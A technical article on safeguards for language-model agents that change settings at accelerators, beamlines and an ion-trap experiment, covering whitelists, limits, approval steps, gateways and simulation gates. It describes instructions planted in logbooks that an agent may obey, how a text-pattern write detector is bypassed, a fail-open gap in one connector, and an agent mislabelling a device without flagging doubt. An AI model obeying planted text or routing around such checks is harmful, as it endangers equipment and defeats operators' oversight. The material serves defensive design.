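# Safeguards for language-model assistants that change settings in scientific facilities

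## How a language model comes to control a scientific instrument

Particle accelerators, X-ray beamlines and many physics laboratories are controlled through software. An operator types a number on a screen, and a motor turns or the current in a magnet changes in a distant tunnel or shielded room. Since 2025, a growing number of facilities have connected assistants built on large language models to this software. Such an assistant takes a request in ordinary English, identifies the devices involved, and either sends the commands itself or submits them to an operator for approval first. It is usually called an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses tools to call, receives the results, and continues until it has met the request.

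Mistakes in some commands have serious consequences. The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, is a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays for the experiments around its edge. If the beam stops, dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines lose at least half an hour and sometimes several hours. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) gives a mistuned radio-frequency parameter and an incorrect magnet setting as examples of small mistakes that can lose the beam or damage hardware. Facilities therefore surround an agent with safeguards, and what each safeguard can catch depends on where it acts between the user's typed request and the motor's movement.

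### From the device to the operator's screen

The lowest level of a control system is a device, such as a magnet's power supply or the motor that tilts a mirror. A controller, usually a small computer nearby, drives and monitors the device. It makes the device available to the rest of the facility as a set of named values called channels. A magnet supply needs at least a setpoint channel, for the requested current, and a readback channel, for the current the supply reports. The two values differ for a while after every change because the current takes time to ramp, and they continue to differ if something has broken. A write is any command that changes a setpoint or the state of a device. Above the controllers, operator screens display readbacks and have boxes for entering new setpoints, and an archive stores the past values of many channels.

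The ALS has more than 230,000 channels. The accelerator of the Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron near Chicago, has a few million, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Knowledge of which channel name belongs to which piece of equipment is spread across many specialists, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can search for the name.

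At both facilities, and at many others, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS) carries channel values across the network. A program can use the name of a channel (a "process variable" in EPICS) to request its value or send it a new one. Writes from an operator's screen and from an agent's script reach the controller in the same form.

An experiment usually takes more than one write. Recording a sample from thirty angles means rotating the stage, waiting for it to settle, opening a shutter, reading the detector, storing the data and repeating the process for each angle. Bluesky, a Python package, handles such sequences, which are called plans. According to *A General Bayesian Algorithm for the Autonomous Alignment of Beamlines* (2024), it came mainly from the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II) at Brookhaven and has since spread to other light sources. A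 component named the RunEngine carries out each plan and can pause, resume or abort it. A companion library, Ophyd, lets plans control every motor, shutter and detector with the same few commands, so one plan works with many makes of motor. Some beamlines add a Queue Server, which holds a list of plans and runs them in turn. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) describes this arrangement at NSLS-II, where a user's request joins the queue and a server with secure access to the controls carries it out.

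### What a tool call does

A language model produces only text. An agent can move a motor only because other software treats part of that text as a command. This part is a tool call, a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its arguments. For example, a call to a tool for setting devices might contain the name of a motor and the value 12.5. Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent program find out what tools a server offers and call them.

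Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a small tool server at the APS. The agent program sends the tool call to BAIT MCP, which has no connection of its own to the instrument and passes the call to the beamline's Queue Server. A process there holds an Ophyd object for each device, finds the one named in the call and sets it. For a device on EPICS, this means writing to a channel; the controller receives the new setpoint and the motor turns. The result returns along the same path and reaches the model as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. If no device has that name, the model receives an error message instead.

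Tools differ in how much they leave to the model. Some set a single channel. Others run a prewritten procedure. For example, the agent supplies a list of locations, and a routine moves the motors, opens the shutter and reads the detector in a fixed order. Du and colleagues recommend using prewritten procedures wherever they exist, because ordinary program logic then determines the order of the steps. Some tools also execute code that the model has just written, and the ALS experiment relied on such code.

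### One request at the ALS, from prompt to plot

The experiment concerned insertion devices, which are rows of magnets above and below the electron beam. Their field makes the electrons wiggle and give off X-rays, and motors widen or narrow the gap between the rows to tune the X-rays. Changing the gap can also disturb the electron beam. The physicists wanted to know whether this disturbance shows hysteresis, meaning that the beam size at a given gap depends on whether the magnets are opening or closing.

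In one prompt, an operator asked the agent to look up the smallest and largest gap of every insertion device over the previous three days, then write a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the vertical beam size at beamline 3.1. The operator specified 30 points over the range, a five-second wait after each move, and five readings at five per second, and asked for a plot at the end.

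Hellert and colleagues describe what followed, and *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source*, by Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, does too. The system, which the ALS calls the Accelerator Assistant, first condensed the conversation into a task description and identified which of its capabilities were relevant. A planner then wrote a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of every step, before any tool ran, and the operator approved it. A small, fast model converted "last three days" into a pair of dates.

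The next step was to find the channels for "ID gap" and "beam size at beamline 3.1", which are physicists' terms rather than channel names. A sub-agent looked them up in a database of about 10,000 key channels, which it could explore only through a fixed set of queries. The ALS had exported the database from the MATLAB Middle Layer, accelerator software used at most synchrotron light sources. Once the sub-agent had found the channel names, fetching three days of values from the archive was routine.

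The model then wrote three Python scripts, one to find the smallest and largest gaps, one to move the devices and record the beam size, and one to draw the plot. For each, it outlined the script and chose a format for the results before writing the code. The scripts ran in containers, which are closed-off environments with their own permissions. The ALS had set the system to require approval for all write access, so the operator had to approve any script that could write to the machine before it ran. If the sweep took thirty points in each direction, it wrote about sixty setpoints to each device, and the operator approved them all at once by approving the script.

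The measurement took about an hour and, as expected, found no significant hysteresis. The workshop paper treats this result as validating both the physics and the agent's execution, but the validation is rather weak. The beam size stayed steady over the whole range of gaps, and a script that read a channel unconnected with the moving magnets could also have produced a steady line. The saved plan, code and data are better evidence, because an expert can check them to see which channels the script used.

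In their January 2026 account in *Physical Review Research*, Hellert and colleagues report that preparation fell from several hours of scripting and debugging to a few minutes, which they call two orders of magnitude. They estimated how long an expert would have needed and did not time one on the same task. The factor is also generous, since going from five hours to three minutes is a hundredfold reduction, but going from two hours to five minutes is only 24-fold. The measuring still takes an hour, so the whole job shrinks from perhaps five hours to a little over one. That is still a large saving on the kind of procedure that comes up too rarely for anyone to have built a dedicated tool.

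### From a prototype to seven accelerators

The ALS team's assistant had a predecessor in GAIA, a prototype that Frank Mayet of DESY, the German accelerator laboratory, described in 2024. GAIA worked at a research linear accelerator, where it could search the logbook, trigger control routines and support the operators. Mayet shared what he had learned with the Berkeley group, whose Accelerator Assistant ran on its own framework, Osprey. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the framework's first version, for which the group wrote the whole orchestrator itself. This code extracted the task, selected the tools and made the plan, and it could pause for the operator to approve, edit or reject a step.

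A US Department of Energy (DOE) workshop then recommended a different approach. Its report, *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (2026), drew on 100 participants from eight DOE facilities and two allied ones. Hellert, Martino and colleagues summarise two of its recommendations in *Status of Osprey*. Facilities should build their specialised layers on top of general-purpose agent frameworks and stop developing competing ones. They should also treat the agent as a "co-pilot", with read-only access by default and human approval for writes, meaning any change to the machine. The agent can still consult channels, archives and logbooks freely.

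In the version of Osprey that its team presented in May 2026, an outside coding agent, a product made for writing and running software, replaced the in-house orchestrator. The current reference agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, and a facility can choose the language model behind it from more than ten providers. The team says it switched because such products change within weeks and a small group cannot keep pace. The facility keeps everything around the agent: the operator's interface, the tool servers, the safety checks and the connectors to the control systems EPICS, LabVIEW and DOOCS.

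The replacement matters for safety because the retired part included the planner, which wrote a complete plan before the first action. In the 2026 design, an operator reviews the proposed action, and software then checks it against permitted channels and limits. A facility that expects to change its agent every few months can rely only on checks that remain when the agent is replaced.

By May 2026 the team had deployed Osprey at seven DOE accelerator facilities through the Multi-Office Accelerator Team, a project within the department's Genesis Mission. The status paper does not list the seven, but it describes two besides the ALS. At the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser in California, Osprey responded to a plain-language request for a tune-up by setting up an optimisation routine in the existing software. It took the algorithm, the variables and their ranges from the record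 of earlier runs. Configuring such a run by hand can take an operator 15 minutes. The routine raised the intensity of the laser pulses during live operation, an improvement that Hellert and colleagues call substantial without giving a figure.

In the Fermilab example, Osprey changed no settings. While troubleshooting the main accelerator complex near Chicago, it compared logbook entries, a parameter database and live readings. Within minutes, it found that an old recorded explanation did not match the machine's actual state. Fermilab's experts confirmed the finding.

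The seven deployments therefore do not all put a machine under an agent's control. Du and colleagues describe the large majority of the agent's work at the APS, where Osprey also runs, as read-only. The agent has searched two years of archives for beam monitors that keep dropping out, and it has traced an unwanted 60 Hz beam motion to a family of magnets and one suspect power supply. It changes settings only in narrow measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan in the injector, where it runs an existing routine.

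### Beamlines and laboratories

Agents have gone further towards moving equipment on beamlines, since a beamline is one instrument with one group of users. Lightfall (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) is a control platform being tested at the COSMIC-Scattering beamline of the ALS. Its agent runs experiments and builds new operator panels on request. In May 2026, it started an automatic scan over two detector axes on real hardware from a two-sentence request. At ALS beamline 5.3.1, another group lets agents compose plans from predefined operations, and the Queue Server then executes those plans.

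The APS has several agents besides Osprey. Experiment Automation Agents (EAA) interprets images as well as text and runs scans at two X-ray microscopy stations. AutoPILOT, still under development, drafts Bluesky commands for a user to review. PyStream's *TXMBot*, a much smaller program for one beamline, reads channels and can run restart scripts from a fixed list after a yes/no prompt.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent connected to an experiment at Duke University on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The agent writes its own control code, and either a simulation check or a person must authorise each tool call before it reaches the apparatus.

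The longest run among these systems took place at NSLS-II. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of Claude Code agents mapped films of nanoparticles with X-rays over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, with high-level guidance from a single scientist. Supervising a run of that length differs from reading one script before an hour's measurement. Hellert and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to neutron sources and telescopes, though they present this as a prospect.

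### What can go wrong

One way to sort the failures is by what reaches the hardware. In one kind, the agent addresses the wrong device. This happened without harm in a Lightfall session in May 2026, when a scientist asked for a panel to control the transfer of samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent listed the registered devices and matched them to the scientist's names for the axes. It marked one match as tentative. For another axis, "LL Z", it picked the wrong device, LS_LLHTA, and gave no warning. The scientist corrected both in a follow-up. If the "LL Z" mistake had remained, the control with that label would have sent well-formed commands to a different, real device.

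The agent may also choose the right device but set the wrong value, by mistaking a unit, sign or decimal point. Hellert and colleagues worry about incorrect magnet settings, and such a setting can lose the beam even when it is well within the range the magnet tolerates.

A correct command can come at the wrong moment, such as a motor move in the middle of someone's scan. BAIT MCP offers some protection because the Queue Server runs writes and plans in the same single slot, so it refuses a write while a plan is running. Du and colleagues point out that the Queue Server cannot block actions that bypass it, such as an operator moving a motor by hand or a second program writing through EPICS. The APS accelerator has no single queue. Lost replies can also cause errors. A command may have worked even if no reply arrives, so an agent that repeats "move forward by two millimetres" may move the stage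 by four.

A sequence of steps can also be unsafe even when each step is acceptable by itself. Moving a detector into the beam path and opening the shutter are both routine, but together they can ruin the detector if there is no absorber in front of it. A safeguard that checks each write separately cannot detect this.

The agent may misread the goal and do something nobody wanted, even without a technical fault. Pandolfi and colleagues collected some 10 to 20 requests for panels from beamline scientists, and the first version of a request almost always left out something the scientist noticed only when the panel appeared. The scientist can then ask for a new panel, but if the request was to move a sample, they may notice the omission only after the sample has moved.

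Hidden instructions can cause any of the other failures. An agent reads logbooks, error messages, notes and web pages, and the model receives all of this as text along with the operator's request. The model can therefore treat a sentence that someone has planted in a log entry as a command. Read-only access limits what the agent can then do, but it does not stop the agent from reading planted instructions.

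This last case calls for a distinction between an agent that errs and one that has been misled. Wang and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that the agent has no malicious aim but may issue unsafe commands because it reasons badly or has processed hostile text. These two causes pose different problems for a safeguard. Errors tend to occur where names or requests are ambiguous, and a facility can estimate their frequency from past runs. An attacker can choose a command that the limits allow and can influence the explanation that the operator reads before approving it. A facility can learn little from past runs about how often attacks will happen, because that depends on who attempts them.

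Text can also be false without anyone meaning harm, as the outdated explanation at Fermilab was. Osprey compared it with live readings and found the mismatch, but an agent that trusted the entry without checking it would have been misled.

Facilities place several kinds of safeguard between the agent and the device. A whitelist restricts the agent to approved channels or operations, and other limits restrict the values it sets and how fast it sets them. Simulation tests a command on a software model of the equipment. A confirmation step pauses execution until a person approves, edits or rejects the proposed action. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. Interlocks, which are separate from the ordinary controls, block or stop an unsafe condition regardless of who or what caused it. Isolation confines the agent's program to the files and networks it needs, and a stop control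 lets the operator end the program's run.

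## Whitelists, value limits and rate limits

When an operator asks an agent to raise the current in a corrector, a small magnet that steers the electron beam, five kinds of restriction can stop a bad command before it reaches the magnet. A whitelist names the channels the agent may write to, and the software refuses writes to any others. A value limit sets the lowest and highest setpoint a channel may receive. Step-size and rate limits cap how far one write may move the setpoint and how many writes the agent may send in a given time. A menu replaces direct writes with prewritten operations, such as scanning a motor between two positions. Permissions tied to the logged-in user give a visiting scientist's agent fewer commands than a staff member's.

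These safeguards catch different mistakes, so a facility cannot substitute one for another. A value limit won't stop a sensible number from going to the wrong magnet, and a whitelist doesn't check whether the number sent to a permitted magnet is right. User permissions control who may give an order but don't check whether the order makes sense.

In Lightfall, a staff login gives the agent tools for setting devices and aborting plans, and an ordinary user's login does not. EPICS can apply similar rules at a lower level through its built-in access security, which sets write permission by person, group and workstation. Tong Zhang recommended this feature in a mailing-list message that Josh EC (2023) answered. Such permissions let the agent do everything its user may do, even when the task needs less. A staff scientist who asks only for a plot is still running an agent that can move motors, and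 an instruction planted in a log entry would reach that agent too. Pandolfi and colleagues also let outside agents connect to Lightfall. The user approves the connection once, and the outside agent then acts with that user's authority until the session ends.

Permissions can depend on the task instead of the user. APEXA, an assistant for X-ray diffraction at the Advanced Photon Source, divides its sixty tools among five specialised agents. The agent that moves motors has no tool for overwriting files, no matter who is logged in.

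### Refusing by default

A whitelist is safer than a list of forbidden channels, which permits everything its writer forgot. Nobody is likely to pick out every dangerous channel among hundreds of thousands, especially since many are hard to identify by name. Osprey's *Part 2*, a tutorial on finding channels, lists SR01C___DCCT1_AM00 and TMVST as typical examples. New equipment also brings new channels, which the agent may use until someone forbids them. A whitelist will have omissions too, but the system will refuse to let the agent use a forgotten channel, and an operator who needs it will notice and ask for it.

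Osprey can use its limits database as a whitelist or as a list of exceptions. *Add a Connector*, Osprey's guide to linking the framework to a control system, shows a setting that refuses writes to any channel missing from the database. If a facility reverses that setting, Osprey accepts any value for a channel that isn't listed.

An earlier guide, Osprey's *Control System Integration*, shows how a list of things to catch can fail. The software decided whether a script needed human review by searching its text for patterns that indicate a write. The guide's example for EPICS has two patterns, `epics.caput(` and `.put(`. A script that starts with `from epics import caput` and then calls `caput(...)`, an ordinary way to use the library, matches neither. The second pattern also raises false alarms, since Python programs use `.put(` to add an item to a queue in memory. A facility can add patterns,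 but a programmer or a model can always write the same command another way.

For the APS, Du and colleagues recommend a more robust safeguard, a dedicated EPICS gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named set of channels and write only to those a particular workflow needs. It blocks all other writes, however the script expresses them, and changing the agent's code cannot lift the restriction.

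### How Osprey checks one write

In Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, an operator asks the agent to raise the horizontal corrector in sector 3 by 0.5 A. A sub-agent searches the channel database and returns the name SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT. The main agent reads that channel, finds 1.2 A, adds 0.5 and calls the writing tool with the value 1.7. Three checks run before the call reaches the tool server:

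1. A master switch blocks all writes unless the facility has turned it on. It is off by default.
2. The software compares the request with the channel's entry in the limits database, which holds a minimum, a maximum, a largest step and a flag for whether the channel is writable at all.
3. The operator sees the value and the channel name and approves or rejects the write. For each tool, the facility chooses whether this question always appears, never appears, or appears when the model judges it necessary.

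The connector, the component that communicates with EPICS, then checks the limits again and sends the write. In the status paper by Hellert and colleagues, the whitelist and limits come after human approval. The two accounts are compatible if the limits apply both before and after approval. Both checks are useful. The earlier one spares the operator from reading requests that the software would refuse anyway. The later one matters because the machine can change while a request awaits approval. If a colleague lowers the magnet from 1.2 A to 0.4 A during that time, the approved value of 1.7 A becomes a step of 1.3 A instead of 0.5 A.

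After the write, the connector normally waits 1 to 10 milliseconds for the controller to confirm it. For critical setpoints, it can also read the value back and compare it with the requested value. In Osprey's published source code, the connector reads back from the same channel it wrote to. If a magnet has separate setpoint and readback channels, a match shows that the controller has accepted the new setpoint, but the actual current could still be wrong.

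The source code also has a gap. The connector refuses a write if the limits check finds a violation, but if the check fails with some other error, the connector logs a warning and sends the write anyway. Engineers call this failing open. Du and colleagues want requests outside the permitted range to fail closed, and a write that could not be checked should also be refused. Otherwise, a bug in the checking code would remove the protection, with only a logged warning to show for it.

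Osprey's response to a violation is adjustable too. The software can stop with an error, or it can issue a warning, skip the write and continue. Skipping a write is risky in a sequence. In a sweep like the ALS hysteresis measurement, a skipped move would leave the magnets where they were, and a script that did not check their position would label the next reading with a gap the magnets had not reached.

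The limits check that runs before approval covers only the single-channel writing tool, so limits on a script have to be applied while it runs. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) describes a layer that handles all writes and enforces whitelists, value bounds and rate limits. The protection is complete only if scripts have no other network route to the machine. The database format in the connector guide has a field for step size but none for rate, so a facility that wants a rate limit should test whether its installation enforces one.

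### Offering whole operations

The agent at ALS beamline 5.3.1 has no direct access to EPICS. It composes plans for the Queue Server from predefined operations, which its developers call capabilities. According to *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026), the model receives a description of what each capability does, the parameters it needs and their allowed ranges. Separate code translates the capability into commands for the local equipment. The Queue Server and EPICS then enforce motor limits and energy ranges and check that devices are available.

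One test measured how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays near the energies characteristic of several metals. The agent looked up each energy in a reference database and prepared a scan of 61 steps, from 30 electronvolts (eV) below it to 30 eV above. This preparation took the agent about one minute, compared with about four for an experienced user working by hand. This is a single comparison, and the measurement itself took equally long either way.

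When a user asks for manganese at 25,000 eV, the agent proposes the correct energy, about 6,539 eV. That correction depends on the model's reasoning, which can fail. The beamline covers only 2,450 to 12,000 eV, so its energy limits should block 25,000 eV even if the agent misses the error. They would not block a manganese scan at 7,700 eV, which is within range but near the absorption energy of cobalt, so only the agent or the user could catch that error.

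Capabilities also differ in how much they let the agent decide. The published list shows no parameters for automatic sample alignment, so the agent decides only when to run it. The `scan` capability takes a detector, a motor, a start, a stop and a number of steps, so the agent can choose the wrong motor.

Du and colleagues likewise favour prewritten procedures at the APS, such as a single imaging tool in place of separate calls to motors, shutter and detector. Imaging a sample from thirty angles with separate calls to rotate it, open the shutter, read the detector and close the shutter takes 120 calls. If each call had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong (an invented figure), the chance of at least one error would be about 11 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single call with the same error rate. This somewhat overstates the single call's advantage, since it has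 more parameters to get wrong, and a wrong starting angle spoils all thirty images. But staff can test the routine inside the tool once and reuse it, whereas a model has to write the 120 calls anew each time.

Menus make an agent less flexible. When a request needs something outside the menu, the agent at 5.3.1 tells the user and may suggest an alternative, and users of that beamline often turn to Python notebooks for customised experiments. A menu would have allowed the ALS hysteresis measurement only if someone had already built that sweep. Menus therefore suit beamlines that repeat a few techniques for many users, while accelerator studies need more freedom and depend more on limits for individual channels.

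The APS allows both running plans and direct access to devices. Du and colleagues describe direct access as "a deliberate escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup, and BAIT MCP offers a tool for setting a single device alongside its tools for running plans. An agent that always has the single-device tool can make all the errors the menu of plans was meant to prevent. A facility could provide that tool in staff sessions and withhold it from routine experiments.

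### Three requests to one magnet

Suppose a facility allows single writes and limits a corrector to currents from −10 to +10 A, steps of at most 0.5 A, and at most one write per second. All the numbers in this example are invented, except the confirmation time, which comes from Osprey's guide. An operator makes three requests about the corrector in sector 3.

| What the operator wants | What the agent sends | Result |
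|---|---|---|
| Raise the magnet from 9.8 A by 0.4 A | 10.2 A to sector 3 | Refused: above 10 A |
| Raise the magnet from 4.0 A by 0.2 A | 6.0 A to sector 3, after misplacing a decimal point | Refused: a step of 2.0 A |
| Raise the magnet from 4.0 A by 0.3 A | 4.4 A to sector 8, where the corrector stands at 4.1 A | Accepted |

After the 2.0 A step is refused, the agent receives an error message and can try again with four steps of 0.5 A, which would bring the magnet to the same wrong value three seconds after the first step. A step limit and a rate limit together control how fast a setpoint moves, but only the value limit controls where it can end up. Slowing the change is still useful because an operator could notice the beam drifting and intervene. Moving the corrector across its whole range takes forty writes, or 39 seconds from first to last. Without the rate limit, forty writes at 1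 to 10 milliseconds each would take less than half a second.

A rate limit for each channel is not enough if the agent can write to many channels. An agent with a hundred corrector magnets on its whitelist could send a hundred writes a second without exceeding the limit for any one magnet. Du and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's total traffic at the gateway.

The third request passes every test. Sector 8 is on the whitelist, 4.4 A is in range, the 0.3 A step is within the limit and no other write came in the previous second. In Osprey's example, a single lookup supplies the name for both reading and writing, so an agent with the wrong name reads the wrong magnet, adds 0.3 A and requests the same small step. The step limit would have caught the mistake if the agent had calculated the new value from one magnet and sent it to another with a very different current.

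### The right limit on the wrong device

Such a mistake occurred on real equipment in the Lightfall session of May 2026, when the agent matched "LL Z" to the wrong device, LS_LLHTA. The scientist had asked for a panel with seven named axes and two cameras. Lightfall checked that the agent's code for the panel had valid syntax, could be imported and contained the right kind of component. The faulty panel passed these checks, loaded and appeared on the screen.

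Limits on LS_LLHTA would have made no difference, because a user of the panel could have sent it values within those limits. The display might not have revealed the error either. The panel updated each axis position twice a second, so if "LL Z" also took its reading from LS_LLHTA, the number would have changed as expected when someone pressed the button.

The agent had marked another match as uncertain, so leaving "LL Z" unmarked could easily have suggested that it was confident about that match. Pandolfi and colleagues report no error rate for their informal panel requests, so the session shows that unflagged errors happen but not how often.

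A facility can reduce the risk by having code, rather than the model, match requests to motors. At beamline 5.3.1, a user can ask to move the sample up by 1 mm, and the code behind the capability supplies the local motor's name, direction and units. Someone can still enter the wrong motor in that code, but the error is then in one place, where staff can find it and correct it once for everyone.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

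Someone may also mistype a limit, for example by entering 100 A instead of 10 A. Osprey's second limits check will not catch this error if both checks use the same database. A limit that is too tight makes the agent's requests fail, so somebody investigates, but one that is too loose has no visible effect until a bad request arrives. A facility therefore has to look for loose limits deliberately, for instance by comparing each limit with the equipment's rating and the range of archived values.

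Some limits should depend on what the machine is doing. Changing a corrector by 2 A might be routine during a machine study but unacceptable while forty beamlines are taking data. Osprey's published format has only one minimum and one maximum per channel, so a facility must choose between a wide range that exposes user experiments to disruptive changes and a narrow one that makes the agent useless for studies. The ALS runs several containers in parallel with different access rights, which could separate studies from user operation, but someone would have to start the right one. Checking the machine's state at each write would be more reliable.

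Settings that are each safe can also be harmful in combination. Several correctors might each move by a permitted 0.5 A in the same direction and together steer the beam into the wall of its pipe. Du and colleagues want the control layer to refuse forbidden combinations of states, but staff must first identify those combinations. An agent with 500 writable channels has 124,750 possible pairs, and larger groups and different write orders add more cases. Staff can write rules for the hazards they know. For the rest, they can shorten the whitelist, build the safe order into a prewritten operation, or test the whole sequence in simulation, where software can also check each device's bounds.

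### How lists widen

Even a good whitelist can lose its value as people add to it. The best figures on this come from software development. Claude Code, the coding agent that Osprey currently uses, has a manual mode that asks before running a shell command, but users can write allow-rules that let commands of a certain form run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

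Many of these rules restrict almost nothing. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python to run any program. An interpreter can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. Otherwise, about a quarter of all active users did.

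Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual permissions work badly. Still, the numbers are counts of saved settings and involve little judgement. The automated check became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. When the check is on, Claude Code ignores rules that would allow arbitrary code, because those rules would let commands bypass the check.

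No comparable count exists for accelerators, and a control room differs from a programmer's laptop, but staff face similar pressure to loosen the rules. Every refusal interrupts someone's work, and widening the rule ends the interruption at once, while removing an entry brings no immediate benefit. At a facility, the equivalent of the Python rule would be permission to run any script on a computer that can write directly to EPICS. A carefully limited writing tool would then offer little protection, because a script could bypass it.

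The protection a whitelist gives depends on who can change it. Osprey's early checks are hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs before it executes a tool call. Anthropic's *hooks as approval gates* warns that an engineer can switch off a hook stored in a project's settings but not one in settings that the organisation manages. The connector's own limits check and the EPICS gateway do not depend on those settings. The ALS keeps its access rights in a version-controlled profile and builds the control-room containers from it, so any change to those rights leaves a record that a colleague can review.

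## Testing a command in simulation before it runs

A list of permitted channels and limits is easy to apply when each command names one channel and one value. An agent that writes its own programs is harder to control this way, because some values are computed only when the program runs. Suppose a script sets an output to 1 V and then adds 0.5 V on each of 20 passes through a loop, and the device has a limit of 10 V. The channel is permitted and both voltages in the script are below the limit, but the output exceeds the limit on the nineteenth pass.

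Osprey can catch the excessive voltage if its connector checks each write while the script runs, but some experiments are too fast for that. The ion-trap experiment at Duke University runs on ARTIQ (Advanced Real-Time Infrastructure for Quantum physics), a control system that compiles the time-critical part of a program, loads it onto a dedicated controller and runs it there with nanosecond timing. One laser pulse lasts about 5 microseconds, but Osprey's connector takes milliseconds to confirm a single write. Wang and colleagues therefore check the whole script before the controller receives it, by running it on simulated devices and examining every operation it would have sent to the real ones.

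### The gate between the agent and the ion trap

The Duke apparatus holds a calcium ion next to a charged molecule, and lasers cool and measure the calcium ion. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes ARTIQ scripts in Python. Its only connection to the experiment leads to a program called the safety filter, which gives it no command line and no route to other computers. When the agent submits a script, the filter takes four steps:

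1. It parses the script and looks for imports and function calls on a forbidden list, such as those that start other programs on the host computer. If it finds one, it refuses the script.
2. It runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer. The run produces a trace, a line-by-line record of every operation the hardware would have performed.
3. It compares each operation with limits the operator has set for that individual device. They cover the frequency, amplitude and phase of signal generators, the voltage of analogue outputs and the pulses on digital ones.
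4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues an authorisation token, a digital permit for this one call.

The list of forbidden items in step 1 is incomplete, as all such lists are. Wang and colleagues call it a screen for recognisable misuse and plan to replace it with a list of permitted constructs, which would sometimes block harmless code.

The token is valid only for the exact contents of the call that the filter checked, so the agent cannot get approval for one script and then run an edited version. It also cannot reuse a token or use one for two calls at once. No language model is involved in the approval decision, so the agent cannot influence it with a persuasive explanation.

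The filter refuses a call if a value goes beyond a limit. Sometimes it cannot determine whether a call is within limits, for instance because the simulation computer is unreachable or the script uses a device with no limits on file. It then blocks the call and refers it to the operator, who can add limits for the device or issue a token by hand. Wang and colleagues also describe devices missing from the configuration as the operator's responsibility, so a facility that adopts the filter should confirm that its own installation refuses calls that use them.

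Operators also issue tokens by hand for sensitive actions, mainly those that could permanently damage hardware. These tokens can allow a set number of repeats and remain valid across sessions unless someone revokes them. This makes each token a standing approval, without the protection of a new decision each time.

### Equipment the agent may not touch

Wang and colleagues keep two especially hazardous pieces of equipment away from the agent, each in a different way. One is a gas doser, which lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber so that a trapped calcium ion can react and form the molecule. ARTIQ controls the doser's valve and high-voltage line, so both appear in the simulated trace. The operator has marked them as denied, and any script that operates them fails the review.

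The other is the oven that supplies the calcium atoms. It runs from a bench power supply controlled over a separate serial cable, outside ARTIQ, and the agent has no tool for it. The oven never appears in a trace, so the filter could not check a command to it.

The doser's protection depends on the filter working and on the doser's configuration entry staying correct. The oven is disconnected, so it would be safe from the agent even if the filter failed, as long as nobody gave the agent another route to the power supply. A new tool for general serial communication, for example, would remove that protection without any change to the filter's settings. Disconnection therefore suits equipment the agent never needs, and someone has to check whether each new tool could reach that equipment.

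### How the simulator produces a trace

Riesebos and Brown (2022) built the simulator, dax.sim, before the agent existed. As they describe in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*, it lets physicists find bugs in their control programs without occupying the apparatus. An ARTIQ program keeps a position on a timeline. To switch on a laser at a certain moment, it moves to that moment and places an event there. The simulator replaces each device's driver, the software that normally operates it, with a simplified model that records each requested value and its time. Afterwards, a program can look up the frequency of any signal generator, or the state of any switch, at any moment of the planned run. In the voltage example above, the record would include the 10.5 V requested on the nineteenth pass, even though that number does not appear in the script.

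These trial runs are usually quick because the simulator adds up waiting times instead of waiting. Riesebos and Brown timed 14 common experiments from one ion-trap system and seven from another. The simulation was 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average, although one benchmark made of many short operations ran slightly slower in simulation.

They also report an average accuracy of 97.9 per cent. This means that the simulator's estimate of the timeline's total length was off by 2.1 per cent on average, after they had chosen the better of two settings for each kind of experiment. With the same setting for every experiment, the average error was 3.6 or 4.4 per cent, depending on the setting. The accuracy figure does not measure whether the simulator reproduces voltages correctly, and the simulator does not model the ions.

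A known weakness of dax.sim is that it cannot reliably predict when a script will fall behind its own schedule. If the script posts an event for a time that has already passed, the real controller stops with an error. Stopping partway could leave a device on, even though the simulated run continued to the end and switched it off.

### What the agent did and how the gate performed

With the gate in place, the agent built a full set of calibrations in five stages. It cooled the ions with laser light, found the frequency of a narrow transition in the calcium ion, cooled the ions further, and measured how the calcium ion responds to light pulses and how long it keeps a quantum state. The operator began each stage with a short prompt and supplied facts such as the direction and power of a laser beam. The agent's first sequence for the further cooling took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator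 asked for something faster, the agent rewrote the sequence to take 19 milliseconds, and the new version cooled the ions about as well.

The agent then worked on magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply, which spoils the quantum state. It designed a waveform to drive a coil that cancels the noise, and adjusted it after measuring the result. The simulator does not include the waveform generator, so calls to the generator could run only with tokens that a person had issued. The signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds before the correction, and decayed over about 1,480 microseconds afterwards. Synchronising the measurements with the mains, an independent way of avoiding the noise, gave nearly the same decay time, which is good evidence that the waveform was cancelling the noise.

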